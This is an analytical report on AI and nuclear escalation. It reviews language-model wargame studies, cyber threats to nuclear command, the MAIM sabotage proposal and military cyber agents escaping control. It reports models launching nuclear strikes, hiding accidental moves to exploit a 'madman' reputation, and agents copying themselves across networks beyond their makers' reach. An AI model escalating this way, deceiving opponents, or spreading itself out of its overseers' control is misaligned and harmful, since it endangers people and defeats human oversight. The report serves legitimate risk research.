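Only one of the three all-out attacks was deliberate. Gemini launched it on the fourth turn of a scenario in which both players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. The other two were GPT-5.2's. It chose a final warning in one game and, in the other, a series of tactical strikes that it described in its reasoning as "strictly limited to military targets". The program then moved both choices to the top of the ladder under the accident rule.

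### What the 95% refers to

Common Dreams, an American news site, reported that the models decided to use nuclear weapons in 95% of the scenarios. A release from King's College London gives the same figure for a milder outcome, nuclear signalling by both sides, and says tactical nuclear use was less common. Both versions come from Payne's paper, which gives 95% for mutual signalling in one section and for tactical nuclear use in another. In *Shall we play a game?*, an essay published the same day, Payne (2026) calls nuclear use "near-universal".

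The paper's appendices don't repeat the 95% figure, but the detailed results suggest that both versions are right. In a tournament of 21 games, 95% is 20 games. Claude and Gemini always reached signalling and GPT-5.2 failed to only once, so both sides signalled in 20 games. The game between two copies of GPT-5.2 ran for 40 turns without going beyond signalling. If at least one side used nuclear weapons in every other game, as Payne's second figure implies, that total is also 20.

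The press version still relies on a broader definition of nuclear use than it appears to. Payne counts every step from the first tactical strike upwards as use, but two of the higher steps are only threats against cities. Three times, a model made such a threat when neither side had used a nuclear weapon. The count also seems to include accidental use, since both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars are in it and both resulted from accidents. A game counts if either side crosses the threshold once, so the figure for games is higher than the figure for any single model.

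In the paper's main text, opponents de-escalated 18% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons. An appendix puts the rate at 14%, or 4 cases out of 28. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) and Payne's essay both give 25%, but that is the paper's rate after any nuclear-level action, including mere signalling. Nuclear strikes were therefore even less likely than nuclear signals to make the other side back down.

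### Concessions, deadlines and accidents

No model chose any of the eight concessions on any turn, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action they took was to send their forces back to the start line, which they did 45 times, in about 7% of moves. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in. The game's rules could be a simpler explanation for at least part of it. A side that made a concession lost territory unless its opponent conceded just as much, and the game could not end in a negotiated settlement, so a person who wanted to win would also have avoided concessions.

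Deadlines also changed how the models behaved, and this result is harder to explain away. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly because it held back while its opponents escalated. With a deadline, it won six out of eight games and reached the level of tactical nuclear use in every one. Claude won all six of its open-ended games but only two out of six with a deadline. Opponents had learned to expect restraint from GPT-5.2 and were unprepared when it stopped holding back. In one game, Gemini predicted a conventional mobilisation on the same turn that GPT-5.2 chose multiple nuclear strikes.

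Payne's hypothesis is that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate without ruling it out, so that certain defeat can overcome the reluctance. He can't check this, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training. He also concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios they appeared in. In one deadline scenario, an enemy nuclear strike was imminent. In another, the enemy planned to overthrow the government, and the briefing included the line "all options must be considered". GPT-5.2 may have been responding to these stakes more than to the deadlines. The best evidence that the deadlines mattered is a contest over mineral deposits, where the nation's survival wasn't in question and GPT-5.2 still crossed the nuclear threshold in both of its games.

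A model that looks safe in one kind of test can behave very differently in another. Someone who saw only the open-ended games would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was too passive to be dangerous.

Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and the models handled them badly. The prompts invited a player to tell its opponent that a move had been unintended, but no model ever did. Some reasoned that keeping quiet would help them, and in one game Gemini reasoned that it could exploit its new reputation as a "madman". Opponents treated accidental moves as deliberate and as evidence of bad character. People also make this mistake, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. In a real crisis, this error can lead to retaliation for a technical fault.

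Payne calls Claude "a calculating hawk", GPT-5.2 "Jekyll and Hyde" and Gemini "the madman", and the results give these labels some support. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, which built trust, but at middle levels it went further than it had signalled in 70% of cases. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time. But the briefing described Beta's leader as unpredictable and fond of dramatic gestures, so a model that talked about its own unpredictability may have been playing the part. Payne replies that each model played both countries and that the differences between models persisted.

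### One question at a time

Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, built a benchmark in which a model reads a short scenario, acts as an adviser to a named country and picks one course of action from a fixed list. There is no opponent and no second turn. Two scholars of international relations wrote the 151 scenarios. Of these, 76 are about how far to escalate in a conflict, and the rest are about arms control, stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, and deciding whether to build them. The team produced 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

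In one escalation scenario, Chinese conventional strikes have destroyed half the American nuclear arsenal. The AI adviser can recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike. In the published example, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the nuclear threat on the grounds that a first strike would be disproportionate and doing nothing would be too weak.

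Across the escalation scenarios, Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were much more common. The combined rate of threats and use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu AI's GLM, both Chinese models. Jensen and colleagues worry that software that suggests nuclear threats this readily could help make them seem normal.

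The models' recommendations depended heavily on which country they advised. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States, although the scenarios were otherwise the same. GLM reached 55% for North Korea. The gap isn't necessarily bias, because some weaker states do threaten early nuclear use as a matter of policy, and a good adviser would know that. In an earlier benchmark from Jensen's group on foreign policy more generally, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain, according to Elbaum and Panter. So which countries draw the most aggressive responses also seems to depend on the kind of question.

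The models' answers also varied when the same prompt was repeated. All five runs of an escalation prompt gave the same answer only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases the five answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An official who asked only once would not know that a second attempt might produce the opposite advice. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent, with full agreement on 25% of prompts, and most of its nuclear answers came from prompts where it recommended a non-nuclear option on another run. Gemini was the most consistent, with full agreement on 72% of prompts, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

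Restraint in one area does not always carry over to another. Claude was among the less forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it rejected arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. Nearly every answer from every model advised against building nuclear weapons in the first place.

To test how much the fixed list of options limited the results, the team reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about escalation and 14 of 24 answers about arms control. Most of the alternatives they gave were listed options with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, and only one included a nuclear element.

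### Why the results are so far apart

GPT-5.2 was tested in both studies. It reached the level of nuclear use in 9 of its 14 games in Payne's tournament, but chose nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 answers in the benchmark. The difference between the studies' results therefore can't be due only to their using different models.

The results differ partly because the studies count different things. Payne's figures are per game, so a model needs to use nuclear weapons only once in up to 40 turns to be counted. An appendix lists 28 moves at the level of nuclear use, excluding those made on a game's final turn. Even if both players in every game had also made such a move on the final turn, the total would be 70 out of roughly 650 moves, or 11%. Small chances add up over many moves, as they do in repeated exchanges between rival drone swarms. If each move had an independent 5% chance of being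 a nuclear strike, a game of average length (about 31 moves, counting both sides) would include at least one strike about 80% of the time.

Repetition can't explain GPT-5.2's results, though. At its rate in the benchmark, the chance of at least one nuclear choice in 40 moves would be less than half a percent. Most of the gap must come from differences between the situations. Payne's models played national leaders in a contest that one side had to win, against an opponent that was also escalating, under rules that gave territory to whichever side escalated further. In the benchmark, models gave advice that had no consequences. They could also choose nuclear threats as a separate option, and so recommend a firm response without recommending a strike, while Payne's threshold groups the gravest threats with nuclear use.

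Alarming language alone doesn't seem to make models much more likely to threaten or use nuclear weapons. When Jensen's team added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that some officials favoured a strategic nuclear strike, GPT-5.2's rate of nuclear threats and use rose by only four percentage points. The largest increase for any model was eight points. These increases are much smaller than the change Payne saw between open-ended games and games with a deadline, which suggests that the visible score and the approach of certain defeat affected the models more than the wording did.

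A third study, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), removed nearly every reason not to launch. It gave nine models the last move of a game between two imaginary nations. Only the model's side had nuclear weapons, the enemy couldn't retaliate, and launching always won the game. The prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics. GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100% of runs, even when its side was certain to win without launching. Across the three studies, GPT-5.2 chose nuclear weapons almost never, in most games, or almost always, depending on the design.

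Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less readily, and a change of language was enough to alter the outcome. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40% of runs with English prompts and in none with Japanese prompts. Touchent then added an instruction to do all the analysis in a particular language, with the rest of the prompt in English. The launch rate rose to 93% when that language was English, but was 37% when it was Japanese. Touchent suspects that Japanese text about nuclear weapons, shaped by Hiroshima and Nagasaki, leads the model to focus on the victims. Translation may have contributed to the first difference, because another Claude model translated the prompts, but it can't explain the second, and a Gemini model showed a similar drop.

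### Turning escalation down

If small changes to a prompt can make a model more aggressive, others should be able to make it less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter, who are affiliated with the Council on Foreign Relations, an American policy institute, tested this on Rivera's game. They ran each version ten times, using one small model, Mistral-7B, and only the neutral starting point.

They first changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Each action in the game has a score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear attack. At a temperature of 1, the average escalation score per nation was 6.37. It was 38% lower at 0.5 and 48% lower at 0.01. The range of scores also narrowed, from 1–12 to 1–5. Jensen's team ran every model at a temperature of 1, so some of the disagreement between runs in their benchmark probably reflects that setting.

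The second change added a few dozen words to the instructions. A short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. Asking the model to write down how it would balance its objectives against the risk of provoking others reduced it by 28%, and asking it to write about ways to de-escalate reduced it by 57%. The last of these prompts also eliminated nuclear actions, of which there had been about six across the ten original games.

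Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, since users can manage the problem at no cost. The results are encouraging, but this goes too far. Every version of the game still escalated over the 14 days, and the best settings reduced escalation on the final day by only about 40% compared with the original. The study also didn't measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims, so a government can't tell what it would give up by using the prompt. Elbaum and Panter chose a small model with little safety training because they expected it to be hard to restrain. But the neutral scenario had no deadline or imminent defeat, the conditions in which GPT-5.2 stopped showing restraint. Users can also increase escalation as easily as they can reduce it, which matters for deciding who is to blame for a model's advice.

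### What a simulated crisis can show

Leo Keay, a researcher who runs his own simulations, thinks we can learn little from abstract games like Payne's about how real conflicts escalate. He describes his alternative in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a guest article for a network of young nuclear specialists run by RUSI, a London defence institute. He supplies an AI model with military doctrine, historical cases and wargame material, makes it weigh escalation against restraint, and runs it hundreds of times on specific conflicts, such as a US-China war over Taiwan in 2030.

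In Keay's simulations, nuclear weapons tend to be used when a country is about to lose a conventional war in one region, not when its survival is at stake. Their use is usually limited, and the simulations most often end in stalemates, pauses or hard bargaining. He says exercises with human players pointed to the same threshold. The article gives no rates and doesn't name the model, so readers can't judge how strong the pattern is. The agreement with human wargames is also weaker evidence because the model's instructions included lessons from wargames.

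Keay and Payne agree more than their exchange suggests. Both found that nuclear use mostly stopped short of all-out war and that the prospect of defeat made nuclear use more likely. Keay is somewhat reassured by these limits, but even a limited nuclear war over Taiwan would be a catastrophe, and neither kind of simulation can show that a real one would stay limited.

They disagree mostly about what the games are for. Keay wants to use them to map the ways a crisis could develop, without predicting which will happen. Payne shares that hope, provided that researchers first establish where models reason like people and where they don't. That would require people to play the same game, and Payne, Touchent and Jensen's team had no human players. Payne considers the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But leaders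 in real crises knew that millions could die, while players in a game lose only points. People might also use nuclear weapons more freely in a game that rewards it. Lamparth's study can't settle this, because its human experts had no nuclear options.

It is also unclear how well a model's behaviour in a game predicts the advice it would give to an official. Touchent presented the launch decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. A system inside a defence ministry would have its own instructions, documents and safeguards, and might behave differently from any version in these studies. Turn-based games also cannot test for a flash war, because each turn ends only after both sides have answered.

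The experiments are better at exposing unreliability. Researchers can show that a model gives contradictory advice on identical questions, or that a deadline overturns its usual restraint, without knowing the right answer or what a human would have done. A defence ministry could run the same checks on its own system before relying on it. These studies can't show whether bad advice would change a leader's decision, because the models either made the decisions themselves or advised nobody. Testing that would require some officials to work through a crisis with a model's recommendations and others to do so without them. Jensen and colleagues list research of this kind among the work still to be done.

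## Can a cyberattack lead to nuclear war?

A cyberattack could lead to nuclear war even if people made every decision along the way. The 1983 film *WarGames* made the idea famous. In it, a teenager accidentally hacks into the American nuclear command system and nearly starts a war with the Soviet Union. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) recounts how the film prompted President Reagan to order a review of the real system's weaknesses. That system has since become more digital. In 2017 the United States began a modernisation that includes more than $77 billion to replace the system's analog equipment.

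Specialists worry less about a hacker launching a missile than about how a government might react to an intrusion. In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace thinks it unlikely that any state would try to detonate another's warheads. He is more concerned that an intrusion meant as a modest step could cause inadvertent escalation. Governments might also retaliate for a cyberattack that killed civilians, or sabotage a rival's AI project because they fear what it could produce.

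### Spying that looks like an attack

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to manage its nuclear weapons and order their use. Rivals have good reason to spy on it, if only to see whether an attack is coming.

Suppose the United States and China are fighting a conventional war, and American spies break into a Chinese command network for defensive purposes. Chinese technicians find the spies' code. They can't quickly tell whether it only copies data or can also disable something, and Acton points out that the war may develop faster than they can analyse it. Even if they work out that the code can only spy, the same vulnerability could let in more harmful code. The Americans may also have learned where China's mobile missiles are. A state rarely finds out whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite, but finding the code proves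 to China that its network defences have failed.

Chinese leaders might now fear that the United States is about to destroy their nuclear forces. They could disperse their missiles or issue nuclear threats. In the worst case they might use a nuclear weapon while they still could, probably in a limited way meant to frighten the Americans into backing down.

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) explains that most cyberattacks require an earlier break-in to prepare for them. A state that discovers a break-in may therefore be right to fear an attack. It might strike first because it mistook spying for preparation, or because it correctly recognised the preparations for an attack.

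States make the problem worse by using the same systems for nuclear and conventional war, which *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) calls entanglement. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either kind of weapon. The United States also uses some of its early-warning and communications systems for both. Russia might attack the early-warning system to help its conventional missiles get past American defences, and Washington might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. The Pentagon's 2018 statement of American policy explicitly mentions the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on such systems.

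Malware can also spread by accident from a conventional network to a nuclear one, and a government may blame the wrong country for it. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, officials discovered that hackers had broken into American military networks and assumed that Iraq was responsible. The hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. A state that believes its rival's hackers can leave no trace may also mistake an ordinary breakdown for an attack, even if it finds no malware.

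It isn't clear how vulnerable nuclear command systems are. Lindsay (2019), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*, writes that most nuclear states have some ability to penetrate a rival's system but that remote access is difficult. Acton considers a cyber "kill switch" for an enemy's arsenal fanciful and expects at best a "pause button", because states have backup systems and could find ways to launch without electronics. The Russian experts Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov, in *Entanglement*, warn that politicians and military experts underestimate the danger of unintended nuclear escalation, but they think Russia's own command system is probably safe from hackers. This disagreement doesn't undermine Acton's argument, which depends on leaders fearing a cyberattack and acting on that fear, not on what hackers can do.

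The risk also depends on the design of the network. Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that a system with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but disabling one hub may cripple it. If those hubs serve only nuclear forces, an attacker knows exactly what it is hitting and may be tempted into a deliberate first strike. If they also serve conventional forces, unintended escalation becomes more likely. A network of many small, separate nodes is the most resistant to attack but also the slowest and most expensive.

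Acton recommends that only a head of government be able to approve hacking into another state's nuclear systems. He would also like states to promise not to do it at all. Nobody could verify such a promise in the usual way, but a state that broke it would risk discovery and a response in kind. He cites as a partial precedent the 2015 agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal companies' secrets by computer for commercial gain. American counterintelligence officials reported three years later that Chinese activity had fallen.

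### An attack that kills civilians

A cyberattack could also lead to war between two nuclear powers without either side misunderstanding the other. One government could order its hackers to shut down the other country's power stations in winter, its water supply or its hospitals. If many people died, the leaders of the attacked country would face pressure to respond with air strikes. If they did, the two countries would be in a shooting war.

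*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) reports that American generals have indicated they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. NATO has declared that a cyberattack on one member can trigger Article 5, its collective defence clause, but the European Leadership Network, a security think-tank, sees no sign that the alliance has seriously discussed how bad the attack would have to be.

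Hendrycks and Khoja think such vagueness can be useful, because a rival that doesn't know where the line is will stay well away from it. They note that no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Deterrence may be the reason, but such an attack could also be too difficult, or no capable state may have wanted to carry it out. A vague line can also fail if an attacker expects to cause a brief blackout and causes a long one.

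State cyberattacks have already done serious damage without leading to nuclear war. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) cites blackouts caused by state-backed hackers and the NotPetya malware, which a state released in 2017. NotPetya did an estimated $10 billion of damage to companies worldwide and may have spread much further than its makers intended. No country responded with military force, but the harm was financial, so the case is weak evidence of how a government would respond to a cyberattack that killed thousands of people.

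### Sabotage of a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Their proposal concerns superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone controlled such a system might develop weapons that cancelled out its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The rivals couldn't rely on a promise not to do so, and they would also be in danger if the state lost control of the system. They therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not the state could control the system.

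States could sabotage a rival's AI project by secretly spoiling its training, then by launching open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. A government that expected this would see little point in racing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. To make it stable, they want states to discuss what would provoke sabotage, to escalate in steps that the other side can recognise, and to let each other verify what their data centres are doing. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation builds the next.

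Critics doubt that the threat is credible. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think far less would be enough, because the most advanced AI depends on companies with lax security, fragile chip supply chains, and huge data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Mazarr's objection would be much stronger if a state spread its AI work over many well-protected sites.

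It is also unclear when a state should carry out the threat. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear trigger in a nuclear attack. AI progress is gradual, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would struggle to observe it. David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months to years. They add that deterrence doesn't need a precise line, citing the American threats over infrastructure. But a breakthrough in AI research might be visible only to the people who made it, unlike a nationwide blackout, which everyone would notice.

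*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) raises a different objection, that a state may as well defy the threat of sabotage, because giving in would also mean losing roughly what the sabotage would destroy, its AI programme. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow such a state down, because it would have to spend heavily on protection, and that everyone else would take its refusal to negotiate as a warning.

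The most serious objection to MAIM is that it could lead to nuclear war. Rehman and colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for signs of a breakthrough and ready to attack on a guess. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but blame the race to superintelligence, which they think would tempt states to attack each other even if no one had proposed MAIM. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, so that no single moment would justify an attack. He proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make their own societies harder to damage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also prefer resilience to restricting progress. Which side is right depends largely on how suddenly AI improves and how suddenly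 leaders expect it to improve.

Cyber sabotage is probably the least dangerous part of MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to hack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Good cybersecurity could therefore push rivals towards bombing. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons it could use to retaliate.

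### Why cyberattacks have rarely escalated

Researchers who study how states have used cyber operations are much less worried. An analysis of cyber actions from 2000 to 2016 by the Cato Institute, an American think-tank, found few aggressive attacks aimed at a decisive result. Attacks did not tend to provoke further attacks, although they did not deter them either. Using simulations and surveys, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) concluded in *What do we know about cyber escalation* that cyber operations give leaders a way out of a crisis. The American cyberattack on Iran in 2019, after the loss of a drone, is an example.

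In 2019, Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan explained why they expected victims of cyberattacks to rarely escalate, whether through stronger cyberattacks or physical force. As Schneider summarises their work, gaining and keeping access to an enemy's network is difficult. A state that wants to retaliate may therefore have no suitable cyber weapon ready, and the damage it has suffered is usually too small to justify an air strike.

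People also seem to react differently to cyberattacks, even when the harm is the same. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) tested this in survey experiments, using what appears to be the same design Schneider (2018) had presented earlier. Members of the American public read about an attack on a power plant in the United States. The nine versions combined three means of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) with three results (economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout). Respondents were more reluctant to support air strikes in retaliation for a cyberattack than for a conventional or nuclear attack with the same effects. Kreps and Schneider suggest that hacking doesn't arouse the same emotions as more visible kinds of force.

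This is encouraging for an attack on civilians, though people who read about imaginary deaths may be calmer than people whose relatives have died. Evidence from real conflicts can't settle the question, because no recorded conflict has included a cyberattack with mass casualties. Researchers also lack a collection of cases in which one nuclear power hacked another's command system during a crisis.

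### Wargames about hacking nuclear command

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer filled part of this gap with a wargame played by 580 people in 115 teams, in places including the Naval War College, Stanford, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of "Our State", which disputed a territory called Gray Region with the equally strong "Other State". Both states had nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in Gray Region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded Our State, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first.

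The researchers randomly varied two pieces of information. Some teams learned that they had an exploit, a way to break into Other State's nuclear command system that would probably stop it from launching. Some learned that Other State had such an exploit against their own system. A team could be told both, only one or neither.

If fear of losing one's weapons drives leaders to use them, the teams with only a vulnerability should have been the most dangerous. They weren't. No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. The results for the second were:

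| What the team was told | Share that used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| It has an exploit and no vulnerability | 21% |
| It has both | 11% |
| It has a vulnerability and no exploit | 0% |
| It has neither | 0% |

In the second scenario, almost 90% of the teams with an exploit also put their nuclear forces on alert. Teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so. About half of the players in these vulnerability-only teams said the weakness had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and some doubted their weapons would work.

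Only about ten teams used nuclear weapons, so the gap between 21% and 11% may be due to chance. But every team that used them had an exploit. If half of all teams had an exploit and exploits made no difference, the probability of this would be well under 1%.

Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence. Players trusted their own cyber weapon more than they feared the enemy's, and 82% of the teams with only an exploit used it in the second scenario. Many teams also planned air strikes or special forces raids to destroy Other State's nuclear weapons. The exploit may have made such plans look achievable, and players were warned in the handout that nobody knew how long the exploit would last.

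The designers deliberately made the cyber weapons stronger than real ones are likely to be. This makes the vulnerable teams' restraint more impressive, since even an extreme weakness did not push them into a first strike, but it also means the game may exaggerate the danger of exploits. There was no live opponent, and only about 15% of the players were experts on cyber operations, with a similar share expert on nuclear weapons. The game also didn't test the misunderstanding that worries Acton most, in which one side discovers strange code in the middle of a war and has to guess what it can do, because the teams knew from the start what the enemy's exploit could do.

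As Acton had feared, some vulnerable teams gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch, or planned to automate the launch, to make sure they could still retaliate. One team ordered commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after any successful attack on its command system, even if nobody had used a nuclear weapon. That order could have started a nuclear war if commanders had mistaken a system failure for a cyberattack.

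### What AI changes

The Federation of American Scientists based its January 2026 report on a July 2025 meeting of about 50 experts. They broadly agreed that AI had so far changed attackers' methods only gradually, because phishing, stolen passwords and known software flaws still worked well. They also warned that AI agents could make sophisticated attacks faster, cheaper and harder to trace. The first finding has quickly become outdated, since the hacker group that Lee described in September 2026 used AI agents that discovered previously unknown flaws.

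The absence of war after past cyberattacks becomes less reassuring as attacks become more frequent. Suppose states have carried out 300 serious cyber operations and none has led to war. If each had a 1% chance of causing one, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none, so the record can't firmly rule out a risk that large. If AI agents raised the number of operations to 10,000, a 1% risk from each would mean about 100 escalations to war, though most of the additional operations would probably be too minor to carry a risk close to 1%.

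Attribution becomes harder because more groups could plausibly be responsible. In 1998, it was a surprise that teenagers could break into military networks. If cheap AI agents let many small groups do the same, a government in a crisis with China will have more suspects to investigate in the same amount of time. The uncertainty could make leaders cautious, as Acton allows, or they could blame the enemy they are already facing.

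Leaders may have more time to respond to a cyberattack than the attack takes to unfold. Malware in a command network doesn't destroy missiles, and a government with submarines at sea can usually spend days investigating. The pressure to decide at once comes from the fear that missiles will follow. Faster attacks increase that pressure mainly if they hit several warning and communications systems at the same time, so that leaders can't check one against another.

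AI could improve those checks or undermine them. Schneider thinks software that combines data from many sensors should make nuclear warning more robust, because it can discard a false reading from one satellite. But the data then flows through a few processing centres. She considers manipulating data there the most dangerous kind of cyberattack, since operators who don't understand the algorithm may stop trusting any of its output. Wilson and Donnelly's *AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare* describes networks that automatically isolate a damaged section and may overreact to harmless events. In a nuclear command network, that could cause a communications failure that an officer might mistake for an attack.

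The older record of restraint therefore applies only in part. Leaders will probably remain reluctant to bomb another country over a computer failure that killed nobody, whether a person or an AI agent caused it. The practical obstacles that Borghard and Lonergan described are weaker, because agents can find new ways into a network much faster than people can. The record never covered hacking of nuclear command systems in a crisis, with or without AI.

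Automation also makes Acton's main safeguard harder to apply. A president can approve or forbid an operation against a particular network, but an agent that chooses its own path could start in a conventional network, follow a connection its planners didn't know about, and enter a nuclear network without anyone's approval.

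## Could a military cyber agent escape its makers' control?

A military cyber agent is an AI system that plans and carries out cyber operations for a state without step-by-step human direction. An agent that chooses its own route through a network might go where its makers did not intend, and they might be unable to recall it. Dubber and Lazar, of the Australian National University, argued in June 2025 that a state could permanently lose control of such an agent, and that the technology was only a few years away. They call the danger catastrophic, a term they use broadly for disasters on the scale of the 2004 tsunami or worse, but they do not argue that it would end humanity.

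### The argument

Dubber and Lazar assume that governments will want these agents and will aim them at the services people depend on. Threatening to cut off another country's electricity, fuel or water is a powerful means of coercion. An agent could also act as a "cyber dead hand", retaliating by itself if an enemy killed its country's leaders or cut the country off from the internet. Dubber and Lazar expect this to appeal most to small powers that can't afford nuclear weapons. Governments that fear falling behind would also have a reason to deploy their agents before fully testing them.

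There is good evidence that states want to attack infrastructure and want to use AI for hacking. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre blames hostile states for three quarters of cyberattacks on British infrastructure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the US National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations.

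There is much less evidence for a cyber dead hand, and Dubber and Lazar name no government that has built one. Like an automated nuclear threat, a cyber one would be hard to make believable, because a state that proved it could break into a rival's power grid would also show the rival which weaknesses to repair.

A drone that stopped obeying the unit that launched it would soon run out of fuel and ammunition, so Dubber and Lazar compare a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident. Software, by contrast, can copy itself, and each copy runs on a computer that somebody else powers and maintains. Designers might build in copying so that the agent survives a counterattack, or the agent might start copying itself because that helps it complete its task. Its makers could lose control of it during an operation, or during development if it escaped the laboratory.

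The argument depends most on the claim that an agent that had spread widely might be impossible to remove. It could keep copies of itself, or of pieces of its AI model, on machines in many countries. If defenders cleaned some machines, the others could replace what was lost. Defenders would have to find every piece among billions of vulnerable online devices, and Dubber and Lazar warn that "certainty may never come". Removing the agent completely could mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

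A military cyber agent would not need to be superintelligent to escape its makers' control. In 2025 Dubber and Lazar found that AI tools could already do almost every part of a cyberattack separately, but were weak at the judgement needed to coordinate a long operation. They considered this an engineering problem, far easier than building a superintelligence. They wrote that there was no public evidence of anyone deploying a fully autonomous agent.

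### The complaint against two groups of experts

Dubber and Lazar think the people best placed to notice this danger, including AI safety researchers, have overlooked it. They cite Nick Bostrom, who argued in 2014 that a superintelligent AI would outwit any attempt to contain it. They acknowledge that Dan Hendrycks and Yoshua Bengio, each writing with colleagues, later recognised that an AI could do harm through cyberspace. But they complain that these researchers never explain how an AI would get from a bad goal to large-scale damage. A government that read this work might reasonably decide to wait for clearer signs.

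Ethicists of war have concentrated on robots that kill. They have debated who is responsible when such a robot kills unlawfully, and whether it might comply with the laws of war better than a frightened soldier. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch have also focused on physical weapons. Dubber and Lazar make an exception for research on AI in nuclear command, where they think the danger is well understood.

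*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists loss of control among the dangers of giving AI to armed forces, and warns that an AI arms race could lead to wars large enough to threaten humanity's existence. But two of its examples, a program that beat a human pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights and a drone swarm that Israel used in 2021, concern physical weapons rather than cyber agents.

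### Worms that spread too far

Worms, malware that copies itself from one machine to another, went beyond what their makers intended long before anyone added AI to them.

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, was built to sabotage the centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have made it. It infected roughly 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran, but did little harm beyond its target because its designers had planned for that possibility. They built it to do damage only where it found particular industrial equipment, and they gave it an expiry date.

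The makers of NotPetya took no such care. Western governments blame Russian military intelligence for releasing it against Ukraine in June 2017. It spread to multinational companies, including the shipping firm Maersk, and even to businesses in Russia. WannaCry, which the American and British governments attribute to North Korea, had spread worldwide a month earlier and disrupted British hospitals. It demanded ransoms and had no obvious single target, so it is a better example of indiscriminate spread than of a weapon spreading beyond its target. Dubber and Lazar put the combined damage from the two worms at more than $14 billion, although neither could adapt to what it encountered.

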